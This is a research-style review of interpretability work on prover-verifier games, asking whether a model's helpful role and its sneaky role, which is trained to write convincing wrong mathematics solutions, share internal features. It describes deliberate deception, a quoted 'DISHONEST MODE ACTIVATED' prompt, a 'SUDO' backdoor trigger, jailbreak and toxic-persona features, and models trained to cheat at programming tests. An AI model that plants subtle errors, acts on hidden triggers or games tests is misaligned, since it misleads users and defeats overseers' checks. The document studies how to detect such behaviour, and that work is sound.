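# Interpretability tests of whether helpful and deceptive roles in one language model share internal features

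## Two roles in one model and the tools for looking inside it

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes internally. One problem in the field concerns role-conditioned models, in which one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) behaves differently according to a role named in the prompt. Developers can train such a model to write correct solutions to mathematics problems in one role and convincing wrong solutions in another. Anyone who knows the right answers can sort the two kinds of output, but identifying what differs inside the model is much harder. The model might use one internal representation for all deceptive behaviour, or different representations for different deceptions, or its honest and deceptive roles might use the same knowledge in different ways.

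*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of its work, includes sample solutions that show how similar a model's helpful and sneaky outputs can be. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. The task is to find the father's age. After one round of training, the model in its helpful role multiplies 3 by 3, then 9 by 5, and answers 45. In its sneaky role, it writes almost the same sentences in the same order but gives 5 times 9 as 36. By the third round, the sneaky solution contains no arithmetic errors. It multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15, and then correctly multiplies 15 by 5 to get 75.

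We cannot tell from the text alone whether the model had also computed 45 when it wrote 36. We also cannot tell whether it used any of the computation it would use to hide a bad trade from a manager, or the computation that produces the honest solution, with one step changed.

### How training produces the two roles

Prover-verifier games predate the use of separate helpful and deceptive roles. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) took the idea from complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak but trusted verifier. The paper's prover always argued for the answer "yes", whether or not it was right. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover sent the coordinates of the plus if there was one, and otherwise the coordinates of the most convincing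 patch it could find. The same incentive therefore led the prover to help the verifier on some inputs and try to mislead it on others, without a role being named in the prompt.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, split that prover into two roles, which they named the helpful prover and the sneaky prover, and moved the game to grade-school mathematics and language models from the GPT-4 family. They wanted to make solutions legible, meaning that a weaker model or a hurried person can check them. The sneaky prover's role was to give the verifier difficult wrong examples.

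Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The verifier, which is about a thousandth of the prover's size in the main runs, first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover is then trained with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more probable. For each problem, the procedure selects the helpful or sneaky role with equal probability and prompts the prover accordingly. The two prompts are identical except for an added paragraph in the sneaky version, which opens with "DISHONEST MODE ACTIVATED" and instructs the model to include a subtle flaw as a study aid for the user without pointing it out.

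The prover's reward, averaged over problems *x*, is

$$R_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[r\big(v(x,h(x)),\;c(x,h(x))\big)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[r\big(v(x,s(x)),\;1-c(x,s(x))\big)\big]$$

Here *h(x)* and *s(x)* are the solutions that the same model writes in the helpful and the sneaky role, *v* is the verifier's score between 0 and 1, and *c* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second argument of *r* is 1 if a solution fits its role, which means a right answer in the helpful role or a wrong answer in the sneaky one, and 0 otherwise. The "1 −" in the second half of the formula is the only difference in how it rewards the two roles. The function *r* must give any solution that fits its role a higher reward than any solution that does not, however convincing the latter is. Among solutions that fit, it must give more convincing ones a higher reward.

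Kirchner and colleagues tried several practical versions of this reward, two of which matter for the question of sharing. They used the *signed relative convincingness* reward for their main results. It centres the verifier's scores across a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role, so that they average zero. A solution that scores below average gets −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution that scores above average gets its centred score if it fits the role, and the negative of that score if it does not. The *correctness-gated convincingness* reward gives a solution the verifier's score if it fits the role and −2 otherwise.

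In the main runs, a round ends when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high with the verifier as the helpful role's right ones. The prover and verifier then return to their starting weights, and only the verifier's pool of examples changes for the next round. Each round therefore produces a separate prover whose two roles share one set of weights. All the provers start from the same weights, but later ones train against tougher verifiers.

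### What the training runs suggest about sharing

The 2024 evidence on whether the two roles share features is indirect, because it comes from the prover's behaviour, not its internals. Within a round, the helpful role's accuracy mostly rises, then falls near the end. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this decline is "potentially" due to weight sharing, since training the sneaky role to be wrong may also make the helpful role less accurate.

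That is a reasonable guess, but the signed reward could also explain the drop in accuracy. If a wrong solution in the helpful role scores 0.3 above the batch average, the prover's reward is -0.3, whereas a correct solution that scores below average gets -1. The designers intended this because putting convincingness ahead of correctness helped training converge. As a result, the helpful role is sometimes rewarded more for a persuasive wrong answer than for a clumsy right one, so accuracy could fall late in a round without any influence from the sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues trained sneaky-only provers on separate weights, but they did so to attack the verifier, not to explain the drop.

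Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, rebuilt the game with Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and saw the same decline. Their helpful prover reached 22.3% on a test set, compared with 57.0% for the same base model trained only for correct answers. They changed several details of the game, including giving the sneaky prover the correct answer in its prompt. Other possible causes they name are that the game requires the helpful role to be correct and checkable at once, and that their prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. They propose having a separate solver find the answer and a "translator" rewrite the solution in a checkable form. One model still plays both a faithful and a sneaky translator, yet accuracy stays at 56.9%. This is not a clean test of weight sharing, because copying an answer is easier than finding one, but it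 does suggest that a model can learn a deceptive role without its honest role getting worse.

The correctness-gated reward provides another hint. Under it, the sneaky role learns very quickly to give wrong solutions but more slowly to make them convincing, and the number of training steps it needs to fool the verifier does not rise consistently from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly adopt "different modes with distinct styles", so the verifier learns to recognise a style instead of an error. They trained a very small discriminator to guess which role had written a sample and measured its AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example (such as a helpful solution) above a random negative one (a sneaky solution). An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Under the correctness-gated reward, the roles stayed highly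 separable throughout training. Under the signed reward, the AUROC came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last.

All of this concerns text, and writing style doesn't show whether a model has one internal representation of deceiving or two, because either could produce one style or two. The last round under the signed reward looks like the most interesting case for interpretability, since the writing style barely reveals the role. Any remaining difference between the roles must be in the content of the solutions or inside the model.

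### When a wrong answer is a deception

Whether a statement is false depends only on what it says and on the facts, so "five times nine is 36" is false no matter what produced it. A mistake is a false statement that results from failing to compute the right answer or to use it. A model deceives when it has the right answer available, in its prompt or in its own computation, and its output leads the reader away from that answer because an instruction or incentive favours doing so.

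Kim and Lee give an example in which a mistake and a deception are nearly identical. The problem says that a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and asks for the total, which is 168. The untrained Llama-2-7b-chat calculates 126 for today and gives that as the total, leaving out yesterday's 42. After eight rounds of training, the sneaky translator makes the same omission with the correct answer in its prompt, and every step it writes before the final line is true.

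The original sneaky prover is a harder case. It did not receive the correct answer, and it was rewarded for any wrong solution that the verifier accepted. A prover that had become worse at arithmetic, but made plausible-looking errors, would get the same reward as one that worked out 45 and wrote 36. One late solution, to a problem about firewood burned from 1 November to 28 February, counts only eleven days in November. The text alone doesn't show whether the model had the right number anywhere internally.

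The helpful role makes mistakes too. OpenAI describes the wrong solutions used to start the verifier's training as naturally occurring. These mistakes are useful because when both roles give wrong solutions to the same problem, the solutions are equally false. If one is deceptive, something besides falsehood should distinguish it inside the model.

### Reading activations and changing them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a token. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, the activation for one token at one layer is a list of 8,192 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A *direction* is a vector in that space along which some property varies. For example, moving the point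 along a happy–sad direction makes the model's text happier or sadder, depending on which way the point moves.

The simplest way to find a direction is the *difference of means*. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, fed their models 100 pairs of short texts for each concept, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". They recorded the activation at the last token of each text, subtracted one activation in each pair from the other, and averaged the differences. This removes what the paired texts share and keeps any consistent difference between them, including differences the researcher did not mean to capture. For a prover, one would average the activations over sneaky solutions and subtract the average over helpful ones. The same method applied to character traits yields persona vectors. Researchers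 must still choose a layer and a token position, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that they often do so by hand, keeping the candidate with the strongest or most interpretable effect.

A *linear probe* is a classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a property. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the property is probably present. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows such scores for each token in two responses, one under a deceptive persona and one under its honest counterpart. Tokens that read as more deceptive have higher scores.

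Researchers grade probes by AUROC, just as Kirchner and colleagues graded their discriminator. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for *instructed* deception, where the prompt includes an instruction to deceive, and *spontaneous* deception, where the model deceives under an incentive but without such an instruction. A probe trained on spontaneous cases separated instructed deception from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.999. Researchers say that a probe or a direction *transfers* when it comes from one setting and works in another, as this probe did.

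A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but it leaves open whether the model makes any use of it. *Steering* addresses that. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the activation *h* while the model is writing,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and watches what happens to the behaviour. A negative α subtracts the direction. Luikham took a direction from instructed fabrication and added it while the model answered prompts that only tempted it to fabricate. The average fabrication rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 6.2 to 84.8; subtracting the direction lowered it to 1.3. Such results need a control, because a push of this size disturbs a model whichever way it points. Among the answers that were fabrications before steering, subtracting the instructed direction turned 96.55% honest. Random directions managed 35% on average, which is a good deal more than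 nothing.

Probing and steering can also give conflicting results. Probes for spontaneous deception did little better than guessing at the last token of the prompt (AUROC 0.604), yet Luikham's best steering directions came from that position. Failing to find a signal at some position in a sneaky prover therefore doesn't show that the position is irrelevant to what the prover goes on to write.

Unlike difference of means and linear probes, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not require someone to name the property in advance. It learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few *features* from a long dictionary. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it. On the problem about Shawna's father, one feature might respond to ages and another to multiplication. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) also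 describes crosscoders, a variant that can learn one dictionary for several models at once, which would suit comparing a prover before and after training.

### How large a cosine has to be

To compare two directions, researchers compute their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Luikham found a cosine of 0.519 between the directions for instructed and spontaneous fabrication, and 0.435 between those for omission, which is deceiving by leaving something out.

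A cosine of 0.5 between two directions would be unremarkable on a sheet of paper, but it is very unusual in thousands of dimensions, where almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. Rotating the space changes no angles, so we can assume that one of two random vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/*d*. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√*d*, and it averages zero because positive and negative values are equally likely. For *d* = 8,192, the typical size is 0.011, which is the chance level that Luikham reports.

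Smaller models have a higher chance level. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) covers values of *d* from 2,560 to 4,096, where the typical size falls from 0.020 to 0.016. It counts any cosine beyond 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero. This is correct at 4,096, but three standard deviations are 0.059 at 2,560, so the threshold is slightly too low there.

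But a cosine above chance is weak evidence of shared features, because the directions that researchers compare are never random. To test whether a prover's mistakes resemble its deceptions, an analyst might take the average activation over wrong helpful solutions and the average over sneaky solutions, then subtract the average over correct helpful solutions from each. Even if the three averages were unrelated (say, perpendicular and of equal length), the two resulting directions would have a cosine of exactly 0.5, because both contain the same subtracted term. Luikham took each direction from its own set of honest and deceptive responses, so a shared term does not explain the 0.519. Milder effects of the same sort are harder to rule out. For example, if deceptive answers were longer than honest ones in both settings, length alone would make the two directions more similar.

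### Three hypotheses

The two roles share weights, but that does not mean they share features. Zeng and colleagues studied a model that generates both text and images with one set of weights, and they caution that "shared parameters do not imply shared internal mechanisms". They applied steering vectors from text to image generation, and vectors from images to text generation. Vectors for emotion kept on average 95% of their usual effect in both directions. Vectors for size worked well from text to images but kept only about a third of their effect from images to text. Sharing within a single model therefore depended on the concept and the direction of transfer. Experiments are needed to find out whether deception is one of the shared concepts.

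One hypothesis is that the model has a *shared deception representation*, which becomes active whenever its output misleads someone, and that the sneaky role activates it. The wrong answer about Shawna's father would then share internal features with a lie to a customer. A probe trained only on lies outside mathematics should flag the solution that ends in 36, and subtracting the corresponding direction should return the sneaky role's answer to 45. In a variant of this hypothesis, the deceptions share a type of character rather than a type of act. The sneaky role activates an untrustworthy persona, which leads to the bad proof.

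The opposing hypothesis is that the model has *separate representations*. "Deception" would then be our word for a family of behaviours with no common internal cause, and spoiling a proof without the verifier noticing would be a separate skill. Probes trained in other settings should then fail on the sneaky prover, and steering with the sneaky prover's direction should not affect lies on other subjects. Luikham mostly argues for a shared component, but some of the same data fit this view. Probes trained on instructed cases to name the type of deception recognised only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications. The cosine of 0.519 can support either hypothesis, because it is about 47 times the chance level but means that only about 27% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

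It is also possible that no deception feature exists. Under the hypothesis of *shared knowledge and values*, both roles compute the right answer and represent what would count as a good result, and the role determines how the output uses this information. The reward formula has a similar structure, since its two halves contain the same verifier score and the same correctness check, apart from the "1 −". A model that can already reach 45 could easily earn the sneaky reward by working out how to reach 45 and then giving an answer that doesn't.

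Some evidence from role-play points this way. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, then had models take on historical personas. Prompting, in-context examples and fine-tuning all produced the personas without substantially changing the model's internal representation of truth. Emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after training on a narrow set of bad examples, changed it more. A sneaky prover plays a role on request, like the historical personas, but it has also been rewarded for wrong answers over a long period of training, so it isn't clear which case it should resemble. If the shared-knowledge hypothesis is right, a truth probe fitted to the helpful role's solutions should also work in the sneaky role, marking 45 as the true answer even while the model writes 36.

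## The view that roles draw on shared misaligned-persona features

Most of the support for the idea that the sneaky role activates an untrustworthy character comes from research on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.) The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

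Training data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it misaligned on 44 unrelated prompts, meaning that it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model answered a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and correct answers had none.

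A prover learns from rewards rather than from wrong solutions in a training set, so the reinforcement-learning results are closer to its situation. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for inaccurate answers about health, law, cars or code. They did not run this experiment on mathematics. Misalignment grew over training, especially in a version of the model without safety training. A reward is one number per answer and carries much less information than written examples, so Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. In its reasoning, the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the models trained towards bad answers sometimes mentioned "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona.

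According to this view, a model learns during pretraining to predict text by all sorts of people, including villains and jokers. Some of these characters are more likely to give wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers can therefore reduce the training error by making such a character more active, which also brings out the character's other habits.

A control from the original experiment fits this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that when Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The spread of misalignment therefore seems to have depended on what the code implied about its author. The sneaky prover's prompt falls between these two conditions, since it announces a dishonest mode and then explains the flaw as a study aid.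 The educational framing did not reduce misalignment when Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on both versions of the code. Misaligned answers made up 1.8 to 5.2% of the total after insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational version.

### Ten features out of 2.1 million

If fine-tuning strengthens a character, the effect should be detectable in the model's activations. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder. They had trained the autoencoder on middle-layer activations from the GPT-4o base model, using pretraining documents. It had 2.1 million features, 64 of which were active at any one token.

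They ran the 44 evaluation prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and computed how much the average activation of each feature *i* had changed:

$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

They averaged this change over nine models, each fine-tuned on a different set of obviously wrong answers, and ranked all the features by it. A feature's number is its place in the ranking, so #10 had the tenth-largest increase. An increase shows only that a feature accompanies misalignment, so to find which features cause it, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. For those with the strongest effect, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They kept ten features. Adding any one of these to the original model makes it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models makes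 them less misaligned. The researchers interpreted the features only after selecting them.

Feature #10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect. It is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that assign the model a persona. Steering with it produces answers in the style of a comically evil villain. It is a persona feature because it represents a character with consistent traits rather than a topic or a single trait. Many of the other nine features concern sarcasm, such as long passages of mock advice.

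The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the aligned fine-tuned models from the misaligned ones. This is less surprising because the ranking picks out features that rise in misaligned models. However, the ranking used only models trained on obviously wrong answers, and the feature was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined, including those trained on subtle errors. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect training data, misalignment appeared on the 44 prompts once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code examples were bad. The toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5%, when measured misalignment was still zero.

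There is good evidence that a handful of features in GPT-4o, present before the bad training, can produce misbehaviour on many subjects. A sneaky prover could plausibly reuse such features. The reward favours wrong answers in half of its training episodes, and making an existing bad character more active would be an easy way to start getting that reward.

### Starting from a named trait

Wang and colleagues found their features without deciding in advance what to look for. Chen and colleagues, working in a programme at Anthropic, started instead with a trait such as "evil" and a short definition of it. In their paper *Persona vectors* (2025), an automated pipeline turns these into prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. Asked about a neighbour's lost wallet, for instance, a model showing the evil trait might suggest keeping the cash and returning the wallet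 empty.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps. The model answers 20 questions under each of five wordings of the instruction, producing 100 responses for a trait. A judge model scores the responses, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or fail to show the intended behaviour. They then average the activations over all the tokens of each remaining response. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

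Adding the evil vector to a model's activations makes it talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector makes it flatter the user. Anthropic also describes using the vectors to monitor models, because the evil vector tends to be active just before an evil response. Subtracting a vector after training that induces a bad trait reverses the change in character but somewhat reduces the model's general ability. Adding the vector *during* that training works better. The steering already supplies the shift that would help the model fit the data, so the weights need to change less to produce it.

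One training set in this work, mistaken answers to the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, is very close to what a sneaky prover writes. After training on it, the models showed more evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information), traits unrelated to arithmetic. All three rose, though, and Nadaf notes that Chen and colleagues found that negative traits generally move together. A rise along the evil vector would therefore be weak evidence, by itself, that a prover had become evil in particular.

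Nadaf also cites Chen and colleagues' caveat that the correlations between vectors and behaviour came mostly from differences between types of prompt and were weaker within a single type. This is a serious problem for a prover, because its two roles are two types of prompt. An evil vector that separates them might be responding to the extra paragraph in the sneaky prompt rather than to anything the model does with it.

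Direct evidence supports the claim that these characters come from pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from publicly released checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still steered the finished assistant. Their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3, so the directions kept changing as training continued. The traits also developed at different rates. The steering effect of the evil vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

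Persona vectors and SAE features are not interchangeable. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, built persona vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them with the 131,072 features in a dictionary learned jointly for that model and Qwen3-8B. The best match had a cosine of 0.35 for the evil vector and 0.38 for the sycophancy vector. These are well above the roughly 0.07 expected by chance for the largest of that many cosines in a space of 4,096 dimensions. But a cosine of 0.38 means that only 14% of the vector's squared length lies along its nearest feature. A persona vector is probably a blend of several features, so a prover study that finds a persona vector active has not shown that a particular SAE feature is active, or vice versa.

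### Removing the direction from other models

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested whether different bad training sets produce similar directions for misbehaviour. If each set produced its own direction, a persona found in one fine-tuned model would not explain another. The researchers fine-tuned copies of one model on different narrow datasets and took the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers. According to Nadaf, the directions from different copies had cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers.

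They then removed one copy's direction from the activations. If *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, this means

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u,$$

which subtracts exactly as much of *u* as each activation contains, where steering subtracts a fixed amount. Removing the direction at every layer lowered misalignment in the model it came from from 17% to 0.25%. In copies trained on other data, the same direction eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment. That is strong evidence of a shared cause, at least among models with a common starting point. It doesn't rule out more specialised directions. As Wang and colleagues summarise the work, the same method also yields vectors for particular kinds of misalignment.

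Soligo and colleagues took their direction from models that were already misaligned, so the fine-tuning could have created it. Nadaf avoided this problem by using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without any such fine-tuning. The model wrote a response under a neutral prompt, then processed that response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The words were identical both times, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

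Nadaf did this in four domains, one of them code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. These span a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. On average, 51% of one domain's subspace lay within another's, compared with the 4/5,120, or 0.08%, expected for random subspaces. Differences in style, such as a reckless speaker sounding more casual, don't seem to explain most of this overlap, because only 18% of the directions common to the four domains lay within a matching subspace for writing style.

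Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the model without this fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misalignment. This evidence is limited because it comes from one model and because the removal also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour that the training data taught. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, or perhaps any character at all.

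Timing made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. A persona could therefore be necessary for learning a sneaky role but not for performing it later. If subtracting a persona feature from a trained prover left its wrong solutions unchanged, that would be evidence that the persona isn't currently causing them, but it could still have helped during training.

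### Villains, sarcasm and the web

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the SAE analysis on four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They improved the method by comparing each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, rather than with the model before fine-tuning, so that changes due merely to training on medicine or law would cancel out.

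Across all four models, bad training amplified features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity. The researchers chose about 30 candidate features per model, and roughly one in five caused misalignment when added to an aligned model. The most effective, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning itself. Randomly chosen features from the same pool had almost no effect. Subtracting a single Gemma 2 feature lowered the misalignment rate of misaligned models to close to 1%.

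These features produce different kinds of bad behaviour rather than a single evil persona. Given the same prompt, three Gemma 2 features produced a megalomaniac's speech, a lecture on how men and women ought to behave, and a call for mass mobilisation. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the features that were best at causing misalignment failed to remove it across domains. A feature can therefore be enough to cause bad behaviour in a model whose actual bad behaviour has another cause, which is a reason for caution about steering results in general.

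Losing a good character may matter as much as gaining a bad one. In a Llama model given bad medical training, strengthening a feature for the model's statements that it is an assistant cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the GPT-4o study, makes a similar case. The same idea underlies the Assistant Axis, a direction that measures how far a model is from its default Assistant character.

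To investigate where the features might come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated 23 of the features that caused misalignment. For some features, the highest-ranked documents were about dark villains, domination and coercive control. For others, they covered various subjects but shared a mocking or cynical tone. The models' training data is not public, so the ranking shows only what kind of text could have shaped these features.

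Unexpectedly, training on the human-written documents never raised misalignment above 4.6%, even after the researchers had turned them into questions and answers, and at that rate about a third of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4% and most answers stayed coherent. Pairs based on random documents reached 4.0% in the same model under the same settings. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role rather than creating a new one. If that is right, attaching the persona to one of two named roles would be a small further step.

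*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment can be induced but depends heavily on incidental properties of the data. For instance, a seemingly instant recovery after a few good examples was largely due to a difference in response length. The paper also reports only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. Nadaf objects that its internal measurements are correlations between successive checkpoints, with no chance level and no intervention. I think this objection succeeds against the claim about signatures but doesn't affect the behavioural finding, so anyone comparing a prover's two roles would have to match their solutions for length.

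### Which character a sneaky prover would need

A sneaky prover has to write plausible factual errors and keep them from being noticed. The toxic persona feature seems poorly suited to that. When Wang and colleagues tested their features on separate kinds of misbehaviour, adding the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. Adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

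They also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating at programming tests. The resulting model scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts, although its toxic persona feature had become more active. It did worse on narrower tests, including one for "tool deception", which measures how often the model confidently answers questions that require a tool it lacks. When they repeated the SAE comparison on this model, they found another candidate, a separate deception feature.

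| Feature in GPT-4o | Text that activates it most | Effect or association |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona (#10) | Speech by morally questionable characters | Raises illegal advice, but not factual errors or tool deception |
| Sarcasm/satire (#31) | Sarcastic reported speech | Raises factual errors |
| Sarcasm in fiction (#55) | Sarcastic lines from fictional characters | More active after training on obviously wrong advice |
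| Understatement (#249) | Stories that play down what matters | More active after training on subtly wrong advice |
| Deception | Conversations in which one character deceives another | Second most effective feature at raising tool deception |

The ten persona-related features point in more similar directions than random features do, but they are distinct. This supports limited sharing, in which many bad behaviours draw on the same small set of personas in different proportions. In a prover that hides small flaws in tidy solutions, the shared features seem more likely to represent understatement and deception than villainy, so a researcher who checked only the toxic persona could miss them.

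Deception also comes apart from general malice in behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. They express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

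Fine-tuning on one set of wrong mathematics answers produced a score of 0.00 on the eight questions researchers usually ask to detect emergent misalignment, but it shifted deception by 0.31. A shift of that size would raise a deception rate of 0.6 to 0.72. Deception shifted the most in nine of the 13 datasets. Across the fine-tuned models, the score on the eight questions accounted for 79% of the variation in anti-human sentiment, but only 28% of the variation in deception.

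This suggests that wrong proofs and other deceptions have something in common other than a villainous persona. The evidence is only behavioural, however, and a model that has lost knowledge can look deceptive when a judge compares its answers with the facts. Domingues and colleagues measured general ability separately and think lost knowledge does not explain the shifts, though they cannot exclude it. Newer models also seem less susceptible. Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of 0.08 across all eight behaviours, although its shift in deception was 0.43. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture.

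### Mistakes and deliberate errors

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 5,000 low-quality, human-written answers to mathematics questions. The toxic persona feature stayed nearly inactive, and misalignment appeared only when the model also became incoherent. The feature did respond to wrong answers that GPT-4o had written on purpose, so it might track deliberate error and ignore honest mistakes, though these results don't establish this. If it does, it would be the kind of feature needed to study provers.

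But the two kinds of data also have different authors. Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on human-written text tended to make it incoherent, whether or not the answers were good, and that having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the text reduced the problem. Vetter and colleagues also saw little coherent misalignment from human-written text, even text about villains. Authorship could explain the whole contrast. A prover would allow a fairer comparison because the same model writes both kinds of error.

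### Two models or two roles

Emergent misalignment also differs from role-conditioned training in ways that weaken the inference from one to the other. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the method behind the GPT-4o results as a comparison of two models, before and after a problematic fine-tuning, but a prover's two roles belong to one model. If the toxic persona feature became more active during prover training, it might have done so only in the sneaky role, or equally in both, in which case it could not explain why only one role deceives. A before-and-after comparison that averages over prompts would not distinguish these cases. The mixtures of good and bad data also had no label indicating which kind to produce, whereas a role prompt provides one and may limit how far the trained behaviour spreads.

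Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing two roles in one set of weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 500 malicious responses to prompts that began with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", and 500 benign responses to the same prompts without it. Afterwards, the models showed the malicious trait when the trigger was present and stayed near their original level when it was absent. In Qwen, activations along the evil persona vector also rose sharply with the trigger and remained near baseline without it.

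It is less clear whether a sneaky prover draws on misaligned-persona features. Su and colleagues generated their malicious examples by instructing a model to be evil, so it is unsurprising that a vector for evil responded to them. They did not steer with the vector or remove it, and they acknowledge that their internal evidence is correlational. When they fine-tuned the same two models on wrong advice without the evil character, misalignment stayed close to zero, which suggests that a model can learn to give wrong answers without drawing on an evil persona. Their triggered responses were also openly malicious, so the vector may have been responding to evil text. That could not explain an evil vector becoming active in a late-round sneaky prover, because a classifier can barely tell its solutions from the helpful role's.

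## The view that one deception direction serves many settings

A sneaky proof and a lie to a customer might share a direction that marks deception whichever character is speaking, even if they don't share a persona. The evidence comes mainly from probes trained on one kind of lie that also detect another. Such a probe might also work on a sneaky prover.

### One sentence under two instructions

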